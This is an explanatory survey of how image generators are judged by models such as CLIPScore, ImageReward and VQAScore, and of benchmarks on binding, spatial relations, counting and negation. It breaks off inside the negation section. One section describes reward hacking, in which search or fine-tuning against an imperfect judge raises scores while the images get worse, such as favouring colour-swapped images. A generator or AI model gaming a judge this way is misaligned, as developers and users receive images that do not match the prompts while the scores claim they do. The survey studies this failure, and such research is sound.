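# Image judges that miss how words fit together, and what search does with the gap

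## Image generators, the models that judge them, and search against a judge

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. The images do not always match their prompts, and there are too many for people to check them all, so developers use a second model, called a judge, to score how well an image fits its prompt. They use these scores to rank generators, to pick the best of several images, and to train new generators to score higher. These uses work only if the judge gives lower scores to images that do not match their prompts.

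Attribute binding means attaching each property to the right object. An image generator fails at this if, given the prompt "a red cube beside a blue sphere", it draws a blue cube beside a red sphere. The image contains every object, colour and spatial relation in the prompt, but the colours are on the wrong objects. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, call this failure "swapping" and distinguish it from "leakage", where a colour from the prompt appears on the background instead.

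Binding is one of several ways in which words combine. A prompt can also specify a relation between objects, such as "beside", which still holds if the two objects swap places, or "on top of", which does not. It can specify a count, as in "two red cubes beside a blue sphere", or a negation, as in "a red cube and no sphere", where the image must not contain a sphere. A prompt is compositional when its meaning depends on such combinations as well as on which words it contains. A false pass is an image that violates the prompt but that the judge accepts. Many judges output only a graded score, and for those, accepting an image means scoring it above a threshold that someone chose or above the rival images.

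### From noise and a prompt to an image

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. The basic design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, from which a decoder can rebuild the image. During training, the program adds a random amount of noise to the latent of a real image, and a second network learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the caption. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at a time over many steps, and decodes the result.

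Flow models simplify the path between noise and image. In the version that Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used for Stable Diffusion 3, training examples lie on a straight line between an image x and a noise sample n:

z = (1 − t) · x + t · n, with t between 0 and 1.

The network learns the velocity along this line, n − x. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps back to t = 0. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) uses 20 steps by default. At the start, the noise carries no information about which image to make, so the best prediction is an average over all the images that fit the prompt. A definite picture emerges only as the steps go on. Different starting noise leads to a different picture for the same prompt, so one sample may have the red cube and the next the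 blue one.

A text encoder, a network that turns words into vectors, processes the prompt. In the latent diffusion design, each location in the forming image computes a weight for each of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes in the weighted mix of their vectors. This operation is called cross-attention. In the running example, the region where the cube is forming has to draw on "red" and not on "blue".

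Image generators have changed which encoder they use to read the prompt. The first Stable Diffusion versions used only the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026). Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5, a language model trained purely on text. Esser and colleagues explain that a single pooled vector for the whole prompt keeps only coarse information, so the network also needs the sequence of vectors for the separate tokens. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) describes the same pairing in FLUX.1, where T5 supplies a vector for each token. Newer systems use large language models, often ones that also process images. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL partly because its language and visual spaces are already aligned, according to *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). Its successor uses Qwen3-VL (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical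 Report*, 2026), and the Microsoft Lens Team use GPT-OSS, taking vectors from four of its 24 layers. The last two systems keep the encoder frozen while the image network trains, so if the vectors lose the link between "red" and "cube", the image network has no other source for it.

### What each kind of judge computes

The simplest judges are contrastive: they embed image and text separately and compare the two embeddings. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, took CLIP as it was, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. One network maps the image to a vector v, the other maps the text to a vector c of the same length (512 numbers in the version they used). Training had pulled the vectors of true pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. The score is

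CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0),

where the cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The factor 2.5 is cosmetic. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines only between roughly 0 and 0.4 and stretched them to fill the range up to 1, which changes no ranking. They designed the score for grading captions of a given picture, and researchers on image generation later turned it round to grade pictures for a given prompt.

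Neither network receives the other's input, so the comparison depends only on the angle between their two output vectors. If the text network simply added up one vector per word, "a red cube beside a blue sphere" and "a blue cube beside a red sphere" would have the same sum, and every image would get the same score for both. CLIP's text network is a transformer that takes word order as input, but Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, describe it as prone to acting like a "bag of words". How closely it resembles one has to be tested experimentally.

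Preference models start from a network of this sort and continue its training on human choices between images made for the same prompt. *Human Preference Score* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP and reports 100 times the cosine. Its successor, *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), does the same with 798,090 choices. PickScore, from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, is the inner product of the two CLIP vectors times a learned constant. These models inherit CLIPScore's shape, two separate summaries and one comparison. ImageReward has a different one: Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built it on BLIP, another image-text model, and let the text and image features interact through cross-attention before a small network outputs a number f. Training minimizes

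−log σ( f(prompt, better image) − f(prompt, worse image) ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two images for one prompt enters this loss, so nothing in it ties any particular value of f to "correct".

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) moved to a larger vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, and had it output a mean and a spread instead of a single score, to allow for raters who disagree or make mistakes. But the annotators chose by aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed standard for weighing these, and a stronger model does not change what their labels mean. If a rater prefers an attractive picture with swapped colours over an ugly but correct one, the vote counts as valid data and the model learns from it.

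Question-answering judges put the matter to a multimodal model in words. Lin and colleagues define VQAScore as

VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.").

The probability of "Yes" is a graded score, so it can rank two images that would both get the answer "Yes". Because the model processes the image and question together, it may be able to check the colour of the cube in particular. How well it can do this depends on the architecture. In many popular models, the image tokens come before the question, so the question cannot influence how the network encodes them. Lin and colleagues therefore trained their own model around an encoder in which the image and question influence each other.

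An older variant asks many small questions. In TIFA, by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, a language model extracts the elements of the prompt and writes two questions for each. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs" these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with answer choices. A second language model filters out questions whose answers do not follow from the prompt, a visual question-answering model answers the rest from the image, and the score is the share it gets right:

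TIFA score = correct answers / number of questions.

Suppose the questions for the running example are "is there a cube?", "is there a sphere?", "is the cube red?", "is the sphere blue?" and "are they side by side?" If every question is answered correctly, the swapped image scores 3 out of 5. It would score 5 out of 5 if the colour questions were instead "is there anything red?" and "is there anything blue?" Writing the questions well therefore matters as much as answering them correctly. Lin and colleagues report a badly worded question from a related method, which was given a prompt about "someone" on the phone and "another person" sitting angrily and produced "is the someone happy?"

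Detector judges replace the questions with rules. GenEval, by Ghosh and colleagues, runs an object detector over the image and checks that the named objects are there. For counts, it compares the number of detections with the number in the prompt, raising the required confidence from 0.3 to 0.9 because the detector otherwise finds too many objects. For positions, it compares the centres of the bounding boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. For colours, it crops each object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to choose among candidate colour names. The colour check therefore still relies on a contrastive model, but each crop contains only one object, so there is little for the model to confuse. The image passes only if every check succeeds, and GenEval describes what was wrong if it fails.

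GenEval covers a narrow range of prompts because it fills fixed templates with object names from the 80 classes of MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Those classes don't include cubes or spheres, so the closest prompt to the running example is something like "a photo of a red cup and a blue bowl". GenEval also has no task for negation.

### Three ways of using a score

Search, in the sense that matters here, is any procedure that uses a judge's score to choose, steer or train towards higher-scoring images.

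Selecting among finished images requires the least from the judge, which only has to return a number, so a yes-or-no detector rule is enough. In best-of-N, the program generates N images from different starting noise, scores each and keeps the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues show examples with N = 64. Ma and colleagues extend the idea to several generators. They first choose the generator with the highest average score for the prompt, then select its best images round by round. With either method, the result is always an image that a generator produced unaided.

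Steering changes a single image while it is forming. A flow model allows an estimate of the finished image at any moment, because z − t · velocity gives x if the predicted velocity is right. The program scores this estimate, computes the gradient (the direction of change in z that would raise the score fastest) and adds a small push in that direction to each step. Rombach and colleagues already noted that diffusion models permit such guidance without retraining, and *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives a general framework for flow models that includes gradient guidance as a special case. Steering needs a judge whose score varies smoothly, which rules out a bare pass or fail. The judge must also give sensible scores to half-finished images, but Xu and colleagues point out that preference models learn only from finished pictures, because human raters can't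 compare anything else. Steering can also produce images that the generator would hardly ever have made by itself.

Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights so that its images score higher on average over many prompts. Some methods pass the judge's gradient back into the generator, while reinforcement learning can use the scores alone. Fine-tuning of this kind is now an ordinary step in production. For example, the Microsoft Lens Team apply reinforcement learning after the main training, with written rubrics for the reward. The judge no longer has to run once fine-tuning ends, but any tendencies its scores encouraged remain in the generator's weights.

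### Reward hacking, and two ways of being wrong

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect stand-in for a goal and thereby making performance on the goal itself worse. People often also use the term for the milder case in which the score rises but performance on the goal doesn't improve. In the running example, the goal is an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, and the stand-in is the judge's score.

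Two different kinds of judge could let the swapped image through, and people tend to describe both as "failing at binding". Suppose image A is correct and image B is identical except that its colours are swapped. The first kind of judge gives A and B the same score, apart from chance differences, so searching against it mostly leaves the generator's own rate of swaps unchanged. The second kind scores B higher, so more search produces more swaps.

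An accuracy figure can hide whether a judge fails by tying or by choosing wrongly. Hong and colleagues test judges on pairs of images, one with visible distortions and one without. A judge gets one point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring the distorted image higher. A judge that ties on every pair gets 0.5, and so does one that is right on half the pairs and wrong on the other half. Hong and colleagues therefore also count ties and wrong choices separately, and these counts are more useful than the average to anyone planning to search against a judge.

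Matched pairs like A and B can also miss a bias that affects search. Suppose the prompt asks for a blue banana beside a yellow cup, and the generator makes its most convincing bananas yellow. A preference model that ignores binding would score matched pairs equally, but it might score the generator's swapped images higher because they look better. Search chooses among the generator's images, so it would then favour the error.

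Several kinds of evidence bear on whether search makes binding better or worse. Tests on fixed images and captions show whether a judge can tell correct binding from incorrect, but the images have not been optimised to raise its score. Analyses of internal representations can locate where the link between colour and object gets lost, though information present in a network may not affect its score. Agreement with human raters is measured on more ordinary images, but it is an average, and search favours the rare images on which the judge and raters disagree. Mathematical analysis can establish the effects of selection, given assumptions about how a judge's errors are distributed. Experiments that search or train against a judge are the most direct evidence, provided that people or a separate judge not used in the search check the resulting images for binding.

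## Tests that swap the words of a caption

A simple way to test whether a judge acts like a bag of words is to have it score one image against two captions that contain the same words in a different order. From 2022 onwards, several groups built such tests to study image-text models in general, not judges of generated images. But the models they tested include CLIP, on which several judges are based.

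### Winoground

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues built the 400 items in *Winoground* by hand. Four experts in vision and language research wrote the captions and searched Getty Images for matching photographs. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and each caption fits one image better than the other. In one item the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Another tests only attribute binding, with a brown dog on a white couch in one image and a white dog on a brown couch in the other. The captions swap objects in 141 items, relational words (verbs, prepositions, adjectives and adverbs) in 233, and both in the other 26, where the swap often changes a word's part of speech, as in "fire truck" and "truck fire".

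The model under test scores all four combinations of caption and image. Call the captions C0 and C1 and the images I0 and I1, where C0 belongs with I0 and C1 with I1, and write s(C, I) for the model's score. An item earns

- a text score of 1 if s(C0, I0) > s(C1, I0) and s(C1, I1) > s(C0, I1),
- an image score of 1 if s(C0, I0) > s(C0, I1) and s(C1, I1) > s(C1, I0),
- a group score of 1 if all four inequalities hold,

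and 0 otherwise. The text score compares captions for a given image. The image score compares images for a given caption, which is also what best-of-N does, so it is the more relevant of the two for search.

Suppose a model gave the four caption-image pairs independent random scores. Each inequality would hold half the time. The two inequalities in the text score have no pairs in common, so both would hold for 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of items, and the same goes for the image score. For the group score, both correct pairs have to outscore both wrong pairs. The top two pairs could be any of six equally likely combinations, and only one is right, so chance is 1/6, or 16.7%.

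A model can do worse than chance. A true bag-of-words model would get 0 on all three scores whenever the two captions contain exactly the same words. It gives C0 and C1 the same score for any image, so the text inequalities fail. This means it also ranks the two images in the same order for both captions, which must be wrong for one of them.

A model that does respond to word order can still rank the images wrongly. Let I0 show a red cube beside a blue sphere and I1 the same scene with the colours swapped, and suppose the scores are as follows:

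| | I0 (red cube, blue sphere) | I1 (blue cube, red sphere) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C0: "a red cube beside a blue sphere" | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| C1: "a blue cube beside a red sphere" | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other, so the text score is 1. But I1 scores higher than I0 with either caption, perhaps because it is a sharper picture, so the image score is 0. A search for the best image of a red cube beside a blue sphere would keep I1, the wrong image.

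Real models show much the same pattern. These are some of the results that Thrush and colleagues report, in percent:

| | Text | Image | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |

To produce the human scores, at least ten crowd workers judged whether each image-caption pair matched, and the share of "yes" answers served as the pair's score. CLIP and UNITER beat chance at choosing captions but fall well below it at choosing images. Another version of the paper, *Winoground* (2022), adds the model FLAVA, which gets the best image score but is still about 70 points behind people. On items whose two photographs come from the same series, with the same people and background, most models got a group score of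 0. Thrush and colleagues infer that these models always scored one image higher regardless of the caption, or one caption higher regardless of the image.

Unlike CLIP, UNITER and VinVL process the image and the caption together, but they do only slightly better, so joint processing is not enough. CLIP's group score of 8% amounts to 32 items, and a disproportionate 10 of these are among the 26 items that involve both kinds of swap. Some of those caption pairs don't really use the same words, for example "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". CLIP's group score is 5.58% on the swaps of relational words, which include the colour swaps.

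### What else makes Winoground hard

Low scores on Winoground don't always reflect a failure to combine words. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) tagged which of the 400 items involve some other difficulty. In 38 items the decisive detail is small, blurred or in the background, and CLIP's group score on these is 0. Another 56 have unusual images, and 50 have captions that are awkward or hard to parse. Some items need outside knowledge, such as which animals are cold-blooded. Others have a caption that fits both images, so even a perfect rater who saw one pair at a time could fail. A few are easier than they should be because the swapped words belong to a compound or an idiom, such as "banana split". Only 171 items carry no tag.

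Diwan and colleagues also had models rank all 800 images for each of the 800 captions. A model that ignored word order but recognised everything in the pictures could put an item's two images in the top two places every time. CLIP had the correct image in its top two for 54.4% of captions, UNITER for 31.4%, and a third model, LXMERT, for 10.1%. So the models often failed for reasons other than word order.

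But the tags don't fully explain the failures. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only on the items with compounds and idioms, which involve no real composition, and it did poorly on the 171 untagged items. Diwan and colleagues also supplemented each caption with paraphrases, so that the two texts in an item no longer shared all their words. CLIP's group score rose only from 9.50 to 9.75 (their baseline differs slightly from that of Thrush and colleagues). If shared vocabulary were the whole problem, the score should have risen much more. I0 and I1 differ in who does what to whom, and CLIP mostly fails to match that difference to the text even when the wording makes it more obvious.

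### ARO and the case against ordinary retrieval

Four hundred items of such mixed difficulty provide little evidence about attribute binding in particular. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced a much larger test, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases.

The attribution and relation sets come from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 images with labels for objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A program discarded any object narrower than a quarter of the image's width or shorter than a quarter of its height. It then took pairs of different objects and cropped the image to the smallest box containing both. For attribution, it filled in the template "the [attribute 1] [object 1] and the [attribute 2] [object 2]" once correctly and once with the attributes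 swapped, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". For relations, it swapped the objects, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and left out relations like "near" that hold in both directions. The 28,748 attribution cases and 23,937 relation cases each have one image and two captions, so random guessing would score 50%.

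CLIP picked the right caption in 62% of the attribution cases. For relations, the paper reports 63% in its main text and 59% in its detailed breakdown. BLIP, the model on which Xu and colleagues built ImageReward, got 88% on attribution but only 59% on relations. For a picture of a horse eating grass, it gave the caption "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

The order sets use human-written captions from COCO and Flickr30k, a similar collection of photographs. The program made four shuffled versions of each caption by reordering, in turn, only the nouns and adjectives, only the other words, whole groups of three words, and the words within each group of three. The model has to pick the original from the five versions, so chance is 20%. CLIP picked the original 46% of the time on COCO and 59% on Flickr30k. It has some preference for well-formed captions, but it often scores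 a shuffled one higher.

This weakness went unnoticed earlier because CLIP did well on retrieval, the standard test, where a model has to find the right caption for an image among thousands, or the right image for a caption. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that retrieval hardly requires word order, because the other captions are about different things. If only one caption mentions a horse, a zebra and a river, those words are enough to find it. The researchers tested this by shuffling all the words of every COCO caption and running retrieval again. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of images with the captions intact and for 34.1% after shuffling. For BLIP, the figures were 81.4% and 69.0%. CLIP therefore kept about two thirds of its score without the original word order. The paper calls such losses marginal, which understates CLIP's drop of about a third.

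This matters because CLIP's training is itself a form of retrieval, in which the model matches each image in a batch with its caption. Unless the batch contains a caption with nearly the same words and a different meaning, CLIP can succeed without learning which adjective goes with which noun. This explanation of CLIP's behavior is a hypothesis, and the shuffling experiment supports it only indirectly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also added swapped captions to the training data, which raised CLIP's scores on ARO, although later tests found much smaller gains.

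### Wrong captions that a model can spot without the image

A model can reject some of ARO's wrong captions without seeing the picture. In the best-known example, it can rule out "the grass is eating the horse" because grass doesn't eat horses. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models on ARO and two similar benchmarks, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that rates its grammar. The text-only models beat all 17 versions of CLIP in the comparison on 9 of 10 tasks.

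They then built a test without this shortcut. They told ChatGPT to write fluent, sensible hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ from the right one only in a detail that changes the meaning. People removed any that were true of the image. Finally, a program computed how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the right caption was than the wrong one in each case. It kept equal numbers of cases where the right caption had a given advantage and where the wrong caption had roughly the same advantage. On the final 7,512 cases, the text-only models score about 50%, which is chance.

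| SugarCrepe accuracy (%) | One object replaced | Two objects swapped | Two attributes swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 90.92 | 61.38 | 63.96 |
| Best of the 17 CLIP models | 96.85 | 67.48 | 74.92 |

CLIP is good at detecting a wrong object in a caption but poor at detecting that two attributes have been swapped. Its 63.96% on swapped attributes is close to its 62% on ARO. ARO's shortcut, rejecting odd sentences, could only have made the test easier, so CLIP's low score there is still evidence of a weakness. High scores, such as BLIP's 88% on attribution, are less reliable because the shortcut may have raised them. Winoground avoids this problem because each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other, so a model that ignored the images would score 0.

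### Whether larger models do better

In *CREPE*, Ma, Hong and colleagues tested whether scale affects accuracy. They generated captions from Visual Genome with 4 to 12 elements (objects, attributes and relations) and had models pick the true caption from among hard negatives. Accuracy fell as the captions grew longer, and it approached chance on the longest captions with swapped elements. They found no clear trend with model size or the amount of training data, which ranged from 12 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. However, human checkers found that only about 70% of the swapped and negated captions were actually wrong. These errors limit how well even a perfect model could do and can hide real differences between models.

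The cleaner SugarCrepe data show a modest effect of training data. In a family of CLIP models from the DataComp project, accuracy on swapped attributes was 50.00% with 13 million training examples, 57.06% with 128 million, 57.66% with 1 billion and 66.82% with 13 billion. The last model also had a larger network, so data may not explain all of the final gain. OpenAI's seven CLIP models all had the same 400 million training pairs and differed in size by a factor of six. The smallest did best on swapped attributes, with 68.47%. More data seems to help a contrastive model with binding, but after a thousandfold increase, accuracy was still 33 points below that of people.

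### Question-answering models take the test

Scores on Winoground rose sharply once researchers turned to large multimodal language models. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) cites other papers' results for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model's group score was 50.75 in one paper, 52 in another that used scaffolding (extra prompting structure around the model), and 58.75 with carefully tuned prompts. Guiding the model step by step may therefore have added between one and eight points, but these figures come from different teams using different prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of that guidance.

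Zhu and colleagues themselves tested GPT-4.1 with VQAScore, as well as CLIP, SigLIP (a later contrastive model) and SmolVLM (a very small question-answering model with 256 million parameters). Besides Winoground, they used ColorSwap, which also has two images and two captions per item but focuses on swapped colours. The table gives group scores and a looser "matching" score.

| | Winoground, group | Winoground, matching | ColorSwap, group | ColorSwap, matching |
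| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 16.67 | 50 | 16.67 | 50 |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 | 12.00 | 77.67 |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00 | 69.50 | 37.00 | 91.33 |
| SmolVLM-256M | 7.25 | 61.75 | 30.00 | 80.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 | 91.08 | 97.42 |

GPT-4.1 gets nearly 70% of Winoground right and 91% of ColorSwap, where CLIP is below chance. The question format can't fully explain the gap, because SmolVLM answers the same kind of question and does no better than CLIP on Winoground. Zhu and colleagues used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 didn't provide the probabilities that VQAScore needs. The best current models may well do better.

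The matching score is 1 if the two correct pairs have the higher total:

s(C0, I0) + s(C1, I1) > s(C0, I1) + s(C1, I0).

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates what models can do, and that under the matching score GPT-4.1 is the first model to surpass people on Winoground, with 91.38 against 85.5. But the human figure is a group score, which is stricter than the matching score, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They also point out that a model can turn a correct matching into a correct group score by training on that matching at test time. This requires knowing in advance that the two images and two captions pair up one to one.

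The matching score is still informative about contrastive models. In the cube example above, the correct pairs add up to 0.56 and the wrong ones to 0.54, so the item counts as correct even though I1 scores higher than I0 for both captions. Comparing the sums cancels any general advantage of one image or caption and leaves only the effect of the pairing. SigLIP gets 91.33% of ColorSwap right by this measure. Its scores contain information about which colour belongs where, but larger differences between images or captions often hide it in the ordinary group score.

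"Bag of words" therefore describes fairly accurately how contrastive models rank, though it is too strong a description of what they compute. Search uses the ranking to compare many images against one prompt, with no second caption to cancel an image's general advantage, so the group score and the image score are closer to the conditions a judge works under. The label does not fit large question-answering models like GPT-4.1, which usually get binding right and make binding errors on about one ColorSwap item in eleven.

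### Images that no search has selected

Search uses a judge to compare images for one prompt, but ARO, CREPE and SugarCrepe test whether it can pick the right caption for one image. Ma, Hong and colleagues name the lack of hard-negative images as a limitation of CREPE. A judge could pass all these caption tests and still rank images wrongly, as in the cube example. Winoground and ColorSwap compare images, but only two at a time, and the wrong image is usually a clear picture of the swapped caption. Image generators also make other errors, such as a cube that is half red and half blue, two red objects, or a blue background, and a judge that handles clean swaps may not handle these.

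The annotators also chose their photographs without regard to any judge's score, so the tests can easily miss rare but large errors. Suppose a judge works well on 99 out of 100 wrong images but gives the remaining one a higher score than any correct image. A test with two images per prompt would make this judge look excellent. But if a program generates 64 images for a difficult prompt and 60 of them bind the colours wrongly, there is a 45% chance (1 − 0.99^60) that the judge overrates at least one of the 60 in this way, if its errors are independent. Best-of-64 would then return a wrong image although four correct ones were available.

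## Tests of spatial relations, counting and negation

Swapped captions mostly test which property or role goes with which object. A prompt can also specify where things are, how many there are and what must be absent. An image can get all three wrong and still contain every object named in the prompt, so researchers have built separate tests for each.

### Spatial relations

People photograph mugs on tables far more often than under them, so a model can often guess the right preposition without the picture. To rule this out, Kamath, Hessel and Chang took their own photographs for *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023). Their test, What'sUp, has 820 photographs in 205 sets of four. Each set shows the same two objects in four arrangements, and the researchers used a tripod to keep almost everything else constant. In about half of the photographs, an object is on, under, left of or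 right of a table or chair. In the rest, an object is in front of, behind, left of or right of another object on a black tabletop.

The model gets one photograph and four captions that differ only in the preposition, such as "a mug on a table" and "a mug under a table", so guessing scores 25%. Kamath and colleagues also counted how often a model gets two opposite photographs right (chance 1/16, or 6.3%) and how often it gets a whole set right (1/256, or 0.4%). These are some of the results for the tables and chairs, in percent:

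| | One photograph | Opposite pair | Set of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 26.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| XVLM (16M) | 50.7 | 31.1 | 1.9 |
| BLIP-VQA | 57.8 | 44.2 | 1.9 |

People got 100% on a sample of the photographs. CLIP scores slightly above chance on single photographs but far below chance on pairs. This would happen if it gave nearly the same answer for every photograph. For example, a model that always chose "on" would get a quarter of the photographs right but none of the pairs. Kamath and colleagues found that some models always chose the same one or two prepositions.

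XVLM, which was trained with boxes around objects as well as whole captions, did better. So did BLIP-VQA, a version of BLIP trained to answer questions. Kamath and colleagues scored it much as VQAScore would, using the probability it gave to "yes" for questions like "Is the mug on the table?" But on the black tabletop, BLIP-VQA got only 21.1% of pairs right and didn't get any complete set right.

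In a control experiment, Kamath and colleagues edited photographs of 25 objects to make each object red, yellow, green or blue. Four CLIP-type models picked the right colour every time, but the same models averaged 31% on prepositions. Each colour photograph had only one coloured object, so there was no second object to confuse it with, whereas "on" and "under" always involve two. The researchers also tested whether CLIP's vectors represent prepositions consistently. For example, they subtracted the vector for "mug under table" from the vector for "mug on table" and added the difference to "bowl under table". The result was closest to the expected vector, in this example "bowl on table", in only 9% of cases, compared with 61% in the equivalent test with colours. CLIP's image vectors therefore seem to lack a difference between "on" and "under" that is consistent across objects.

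One explanation is that spatial phrases are rare in the training captions. Kamath and colleagues searched for twelve of them in LAION-2B, a web collection used to train open versions of CLIP. After they removed non-spatial uses like "under $25", the phrases appeared in 0.22% of captions. "To the left of" appeared in about five captions per million. Even these captions can be ambiguous, because some writers mean the viewer's left and others mean the left of the person in the photograph. And as with swapped adjectives, CLIP can usually match captions to images in training without learning to tell spatial relations apart.

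Using a more common word, "background", improved the results. It appears in 0.84% of the captions, about four times as often as all twelve phrases together. When CLIP models trained on LAION had to decide which of two objects was "behind" the other, they were right 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. With captions of the form "a cup with a bowl in the background", they were right 67% of the time. So these models can detect some depth, but testing them with "behind" doesn't show it.

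The What'sUp results cover only models from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4.1's high score on Winoground suggests that large question-answering models have improved, but that score combines spatial swaps with all the other kinds of swap, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 tells left from right.

### Counting

Paiss and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, built the test CountBench from web images whose captions contain a number from "two" to "ten". They kept an image if an object detector's count of its most common object matched the caption, and people then checked the results. The final test has 60 images for each number, 540 in all, with captions such as "three purebred chihuahuas running on the beach". The model compares each image with nine versions of its caption, one per number, so chance accuracy is 11.1%.

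CLIP (ViT-B/32) chose the right number 31.67% of the time and was off by 1.53 on average. A replication, *CountCLIP* (2024), measured 27.5% for the same kind of model. As with prepositions, the training data give little help, particularly for high numbers. The program found over 158,000 suitable images for "two" but only about 100 for "ten". People tend to write "a group of" or "many" when there are more than six objects.

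Paiss and colleagues also had CLIP choose the five best images from a large collection for captions such as "a photo of six dogs", which is closer to what a judge does in best-of-N. For numbers above three, the chosen images often showed an arbitrary number of objects, and CLIP chose the same images for several numbers. For "nine hearts", one of the chosen images had 11 hearts and a printed "9".

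Further training with captions that gave the wrong number as hard negatives raised CLIP's accuracy on CountBench to 75.93%. A model that compares separate image and text vectors can therefore learn to count to ten, although accuracy still dropped for some of the higher numbers.

Large question-answering models have a different problem. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, on 1,392 images, most of which contradict common knowledge. The researchers gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a fourth stripe to an Adidas-like logo, and removed or replaced a piece on a chessboard. A typical question is "How many legs does this animal have?" The questions are open-ended, so there is no fixed chance level.

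All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, which they could have done from memory. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been right for the usual version. The 17.05% overstates how well the models count, because one of the seven kinds of picture is optical illusions with a yes-or-no question, where they scored 50.87%, about the same as guessing. The average over the other six is about 11%.

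These errors don't simply grow with the number of objects. Models failed at telling two legs from three, yet some of them could count the pieces on a chessboard. The table gives accuracy for four models, and the share of answers that matched the usual version, in percent:

| | Legs | Chess pieces | All seven kinds | Usual answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.52 | 8.68 | 13.88 | 76.62 |
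| o3 | 0.92 | 42.71 | 18.50 | 74.81 |
| GPT-5 | 4.76 | 84.72 | 30.72 | 57.36 |
| Moondream-2B | 74.36 | 35.07 | 33.27 | 46.78 |

GPT-5 got most of the chessboards right but almost none of the animals. Moondream-2B, a small model trained explicitly to count, did far better on legs than any of the large general models. Larger models seem to do worse in some cases. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer 67.94% of the time, compared with 52.56% for the 7-billion version. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which scored 17.71%, were the newest models in the comparison, and later ones may have improved.

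Models can also take the usual answer from a pattern in the image rather than from prior knowledge. Vo and colleagues drew grids of dots or tally marks that followed a regular pattern except in one cell, and asked models how many that cell contained. The models were right 22.44% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern.

The models may well have the information they need. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of one small model's vision encoder, and it told four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The whole model scored 49.71% on the same images, about the same as guessing. The classifier could have relied partly on traces of the editing that added the fifth leg, but it also did well on plain drawings of four or five rectangles, which a program generated without such editing.

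### Negation

Negation needs a test in which the forbidden object is plausible, since few people would expect a shark in a kitchen. For NegBench, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, paired an object in the picture with one that often accompanies it but is absent this time. They filled in three templates: the image includes A, it does not include B, or it includes A but not B. A language model then rephrased the captions to vary the wording. Each item has one correct caption and three wrong ones, so chance is 25%. For a picture with a person and no fork, the correct caption is "A person is present in this image, but there's no fork." The wrong ones are:

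- "No person is present in this image."
- "A fork is shown in this image."
- "This image shows a fork, with no person in sight."

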